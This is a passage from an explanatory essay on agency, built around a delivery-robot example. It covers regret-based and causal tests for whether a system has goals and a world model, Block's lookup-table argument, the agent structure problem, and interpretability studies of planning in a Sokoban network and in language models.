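Richens and colleagues point out that an observer who knows the environment can fully determine an agent's reward only by seeing its best policy in several environments. Symmetrically, an observer who knows the goal can fully determine the environment only by seeing the best policies for several goals. This helps explain why the causal test, which looks for goals, varies the environment. Richens and Everitt also vary the environment, but to learn about the environment itself. The observer knows what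 each change was and can infer the parts that stayed the same from the agent's choices.

### Two ways to interpret a switch

Suppose a delivery robot can win a prize either by getting up a slippery ramp on its next try or by entering a lottery. An observer gradually raises the chance of winning the lottery. The robot picks the ramp while that chance is below 0.7 and the lottery once it is above 0.7.

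If the robot's preferences satisfy the axioms, it considers the ramp as good as a 70% lottery, so it believes it has a 0.7 probability of getting up, though it could be wrong. If the robot has low regret, the two options must actually be about equally good when it switches, so it gets up the ramp about 70% of the time, whether or not it has any beliefs.

One of the two readings is wrong if the ramp actually works only half the time. When the lottery's chance is 0.69, the robot still picks the ramp and gives up more than a quarter of its best possible chance of winning. An evaluator who tried the ramp would see this and reject the assumption of low regret, but could still use the axioms to correctly infer that the robot's belief is 0.7. If instead the ramp works 70% of the time, an engineer who had measured this could write the right choices into a list for the robot to follow. The switch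 would then correctly show how well the ramp works, but the robot might have no beliefs.

The causal test also looks for a switch, but it uses only the fact that the switch happens, which can help when the exact switching point has more than one possible explanation. In the mouse example, going right is better whenever the cheese is on the right more than half the time. A mouse that keeps going right until that chance falls below 0.4 may overestimate how often the cheese is there, or it may be right about the cheese but also value being in the right-hand square at a fifth of a piece of cheese.

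To find out, the experimenter can make the goal cut by handing out cheese by coin flip, wherever the mouse ends up, and then change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. A mouse that likes the right-hand square will start going left, because it will then usually slip to the right, whereas a mouse that was only mistaken about the cheese has no reason to change.

### Agents that are nearly optimal by their own model

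Richens and colleagues' theorem compares the agent's chance of success with the best possible chance in the real environment. They note that the theorem also holds if both chances come from the agent's own world model, M:

chance of success according to M ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance according to M

Suppose the robot gets up the ramp in 70% of its tries but believes it succeeds in only 40%. As before, the observer offers it two alternatives: turn left and then succeed at most k times in ten tries, or turn right and then succeed more than k times.

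| k | Chance of at most k successes, according to the robot | True chance of at most k successes | Robot's first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.01 | Right |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.05 | Left |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Left |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.62 | Left |

The robot switches between k = 3 and k = 4, so the observer's estimate is 3.5 divided by 10, or 0.35. This is close to what the robot believes but far from the true value. At k = 4 the robot turns left and succeeds about 5% of the time, when turning right would have succeeded 95% of the time. The robot badly violates the original assumption but satisfies the new one perfectly.

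With this change, the regret theorem becomes a representation theorem, because it derives beliefs from consistent choices. Its consistency requirements are weaker than Savage's axioms, which Richens and colleagues consider an advantage because most current AI systems don't satisfy those axioms.

In other ways the new theorem assumes more. Savage's theorem derives the agent's utilities, but here the observer supplies a goal and assumes that the agent pursues it. A robot that disliked turning left would switch later, and the observer would mistake this dislike for confidence about the ramp. The agent's model must also have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities.

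An observer can confirm from the choices alone that some model fits them, but not that the robot has a model. Some choices fit no model well. Suppose the robot turns left at k = 4 but right at k = 5. No probability makes both "at most 4 successes" and "more than 5 successes" the better bet. The best-fitting model gives the ramp a probability of 0.5, but each choice still falls 39% short of the alternative. An observer who allowed a failure rate of only 0.1 could therefore rule out the assumption.

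### Why new environments require more causal knowledge

Richens and colleagues concluded that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

The earlier example of the wet ramp and the lamp shows the harm this can do. In one building, water on the ramp triggers the lamp. In another, heat from the lamp melts frost and wets the ramp. In both buildings, the ramp is wet half the time, and the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the ramp is wet and 10% when it is dry. The robot gets up a dry ramp 70% of the time and a wet one 30% of the time. It could instead take a lift that works 60% of the time, but it has to choose before it sees the ramp.

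| | Water triggers the lamp | The lamp melts frost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wet ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting up the ramp | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a wet ramp after someone unplugs the lamp | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of getting up the ramp after someone unplugs the lamp | 0.50 | 0.66 |

While the lamp is plugged in, the robot should take the lift in both buildings. The transition probabilities are identical, so whatever the robot's goal, the same policy would be best in both. Once someone unplugs the lamp, the lift is still better in the first building, but the ramp is better in the second. A robot that used the same policy in both would lose 0.10 in one or 0.06 in the other. To avoid both losses, its policy has to reflect which way the causation runs.

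Nayebi places both kinds of regret theorem at the same level of causal knowledge, which covers the effects of interventions but not counterfactuals. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues because the two kinds of theorem involve different interventions. An agent with many goals has to know what its own actions do, while an agent that copes with changed environments also has to know what happens when someone else changes the lamp.

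The comparison is limited, however, because Richens and Everitt's agent has only one utility function, so it needs to know only about variables that affect that utility. For example, a robot that could get upstairs after any change to the building might know nothing about the kitchen, but it would have to know about every room to pursue whatever goal it was given. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue many goals.

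### Five systems under the three tests

The table below applies all three tests to systems from earlier examples. The lookup table is a list of choices prepared in advance, and the frozen policy accepts goals but no longer learns.

| System | Causal test | Rationality axioms | Regret bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails, unless the test includes its designers | It makes too few choices to reveal its beliefs | It does well at one goal in one environment, so an observer can recover very little |
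| Random policy | Fails | A false model can fit the policy, but a full set of random choices would violate the axioms | Fails wherever one option is clearly better |
| Lookup table | Passes if it has entries for news about changed consequences | Passes if its entries are consistent | Passes for the goals and changes it covers |
| Frozen trained policy | Usually fails, unless the test includes its training | Passes if its choices are consistent | Can pass for new goals and still fail in new environments |
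| Adaptive learner | Passes once it has had time to learn | Can pass at any one time, but its beliefs change | Fails until it has learned |

The causal test and the regret bounds can give opposite results for the frozen policy and the adaptive learner. Suppose a robot with a frozen policy can achieve almost any goal in its building. An observer can recover an accurate model of the building from the robot's choices. But if someone reverses its controls, the robot will drive the wrong way every time, so it isn't an agent by the causal test.

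An adaptive learner new to the building does badly at first, so an observer can't recover a model of the building from its choices. If it learns to reach the kitchen, and learns again after someone reverses the controls, it counts as an agent under the causal test, with the kitchen as its goal. Regret is therefore the right measure of what a system can do in its current surroundings, but finding out whether it will keep pursuing a goal when those surroundings change requires the causal test.

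A lookup table with the right entries can pass all three tests. Passing them therefore doesn't show that a system has an internal model.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a lookup table that can hold a conversation. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so programmers list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the person replies, the machine searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

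The machine can respond sensibly to anything a person might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays well against two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so a system could respond sensibly in every possible situation and still not be intelligent.

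A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, behaviour might be enough to identify intelligence. But the reply is about intelligence, and a table with no internal model could still make all the choices that the regret theorems require.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimates that an hour of conversation would require about 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. That is a good reply for his purpose, but an observer who wants to know what is inside an actual system can still rule out a table that wouldn't fit in the universe.

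Someone could also change the definition to require that a system avoid this explosive growth. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it concedes his main point. The condition may also fail to exclude some strange cases, such as Block's example of a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. Its task wouldn't grow explosively with the length of the conversation, but Block doubts that the computer would be intelligent. Unlike the table, though, the simulation would have to reproduce the processes that used the person's world model, if their brain contained one.

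### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A lookup table isn't automatically a counterexample to his version of the claim, because the architecture could be in the process that produced the table. Block's machine would then get its agency from its programmers, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers.

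johnswentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, described a version of the question as a possible selection theorem. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, this version came with a bounty for progress and made the question more popular.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, looks for structure inside the system. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model that it updates from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose among those results. Altair wants a theorem that would give the minimum amount of this structure a system must have, given its size, running time and performance.

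Such a theorem would have to exclude simple tricks. For example, a robot can solve any maze without loops by following the left-hand wall, so good performance in these mazes doesn't require much structure. The theorem would therefore need more varied environments. It would also have to exclude lookup tables, and Altair suggests two ways to do so.

One way to exclude lookup tables is to limit the length of a system's description. If a system makes one of two possible observations at each step, a table needs about a million rows for sequences of 20 observations and about 10^30 for sequences of 100. A system with a shorter description and the same behaviour must use some pattern in the table. But the limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude real agents as well.

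The other is to test a system in more environments than the table covers. A table will fail when it has no row for an observation, whereas a system with a model and a planner may still succeed.

The delivery robot shows how these two requirements could lead to an internal model. In the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions, an observer who uses 250 tries for each transition can offer 500,000 either-or goals. A table of the correct first turn for each goal would fit within a generous size limit. Under a stricter limit, the robot could store only the switching point for each transition, which takes 2,000 numbers. If a switching point is 175, the robot turns right when k is below 175 and left otherwise.

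This shorter list contains almost the same information as the transition probabilities, since 175 successes in 250 tries is 0.7. But the robot uses the number only as a cut-off. If the observer asks about 400 tries, the robot has no entry to look up. It could find the right answer by calculating that it should expect 0.7 × 400, or 280, successes. It would then be using a stored probability to predict the outcome, which is what an internal model does.

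This works because the goals are simple and a single number summarises all the right answers for each transition. Other short and robust systems might rely on a collection of shortcuts instead. Altair hasn't stated a conjecture yet, because several terms, including "agent structure", still need definitions. Altair would be just as excited by a proof that a system can perform robustly without any agent structure.

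### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations for all possible goals taken together. But a robot that uses a lookup table reads only one row for each goal, so its internal state at any moment might contain very little of the model. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it uses an internal model.

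Examining an agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. An agent with an accurate world model might plan so badly that its regret is too high for the theorem to apply, but a probe might still find the model. However, the probe might compute the answer itself, in which case the model is partly in the probe rather than the agent.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses the Othello network, from which probes can read the positions on the board. The same kind of probe fails on a network with random weights, so the information comes from training. Richens and colleagues, however, count a representation of the current state as a world model only if it also predicts what actions will do.

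The most detailed evidence of prediction and planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull the boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game without an explicit world model.

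The network can't have memorised every puzzle. Even without walls, four boxes and four targets can be arranged in about 400 billion ways on the 8-by-8 board, and the network was trained on only 250 million moves. It might still have relied on complicated rules of thumb, so Bush and colleagues looked for evidence that it planned.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the network's activations for that one square. These probes did far better than probes that used the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

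When Bush and colleagues mapped the predictions for the whole board, they often saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that wouldn't work. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate.

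To test whether the network used these plans, the experimenters designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed its activations to represent that it would never use the squares on the short route and would start along the long one. They counted a change as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

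| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, after random changes | Box takes the long route | Same, after random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the network's plans affect what it does. The plans also appeared during training at about the time the network began to solve more puzzles when given extra computing time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from individual examples. The experiments show only that the network predicts the results of moves it plans to make, whereas a full world model would predict the results of any move.

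Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that an agent must already have a causal world model to respond appropriately when someone alters its model. Bush and colleagues avoid this problem because they measured the network's responses rather than assuming they would be appropriate, and the random changes show that the result could have been different.

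*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a Sokoban network with the same architecture in more detail. Each of the network's channels holds a value for every square, and the paper finds that many of them directly represent how likely the player is to move in a particular direction, soon or much later.

The evidence for planning in language models is more mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether linear probes could predict later tokens (words or parts of words) in ordinary text from a model's activations. The predictions became less accurate for tokens further ahead. At eight tokens, they were no better than guesses based on how common each token is, in every layer of all three models. Linear probes could have missed information that the models store in a more complicated form, and ordinary text may give a model little reason to plan that far ahead.

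In one test, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The probes did fairly well for some models, including Qwen3-8B, and worse for others. The experimenters then altered the features the probes had found, to make the model name the animal from a different prompt. This worked less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, so they concluded that the models probably weren't planning the animal in advance. The probes may have picked up clues in the prompt that made the animal easy to guess.
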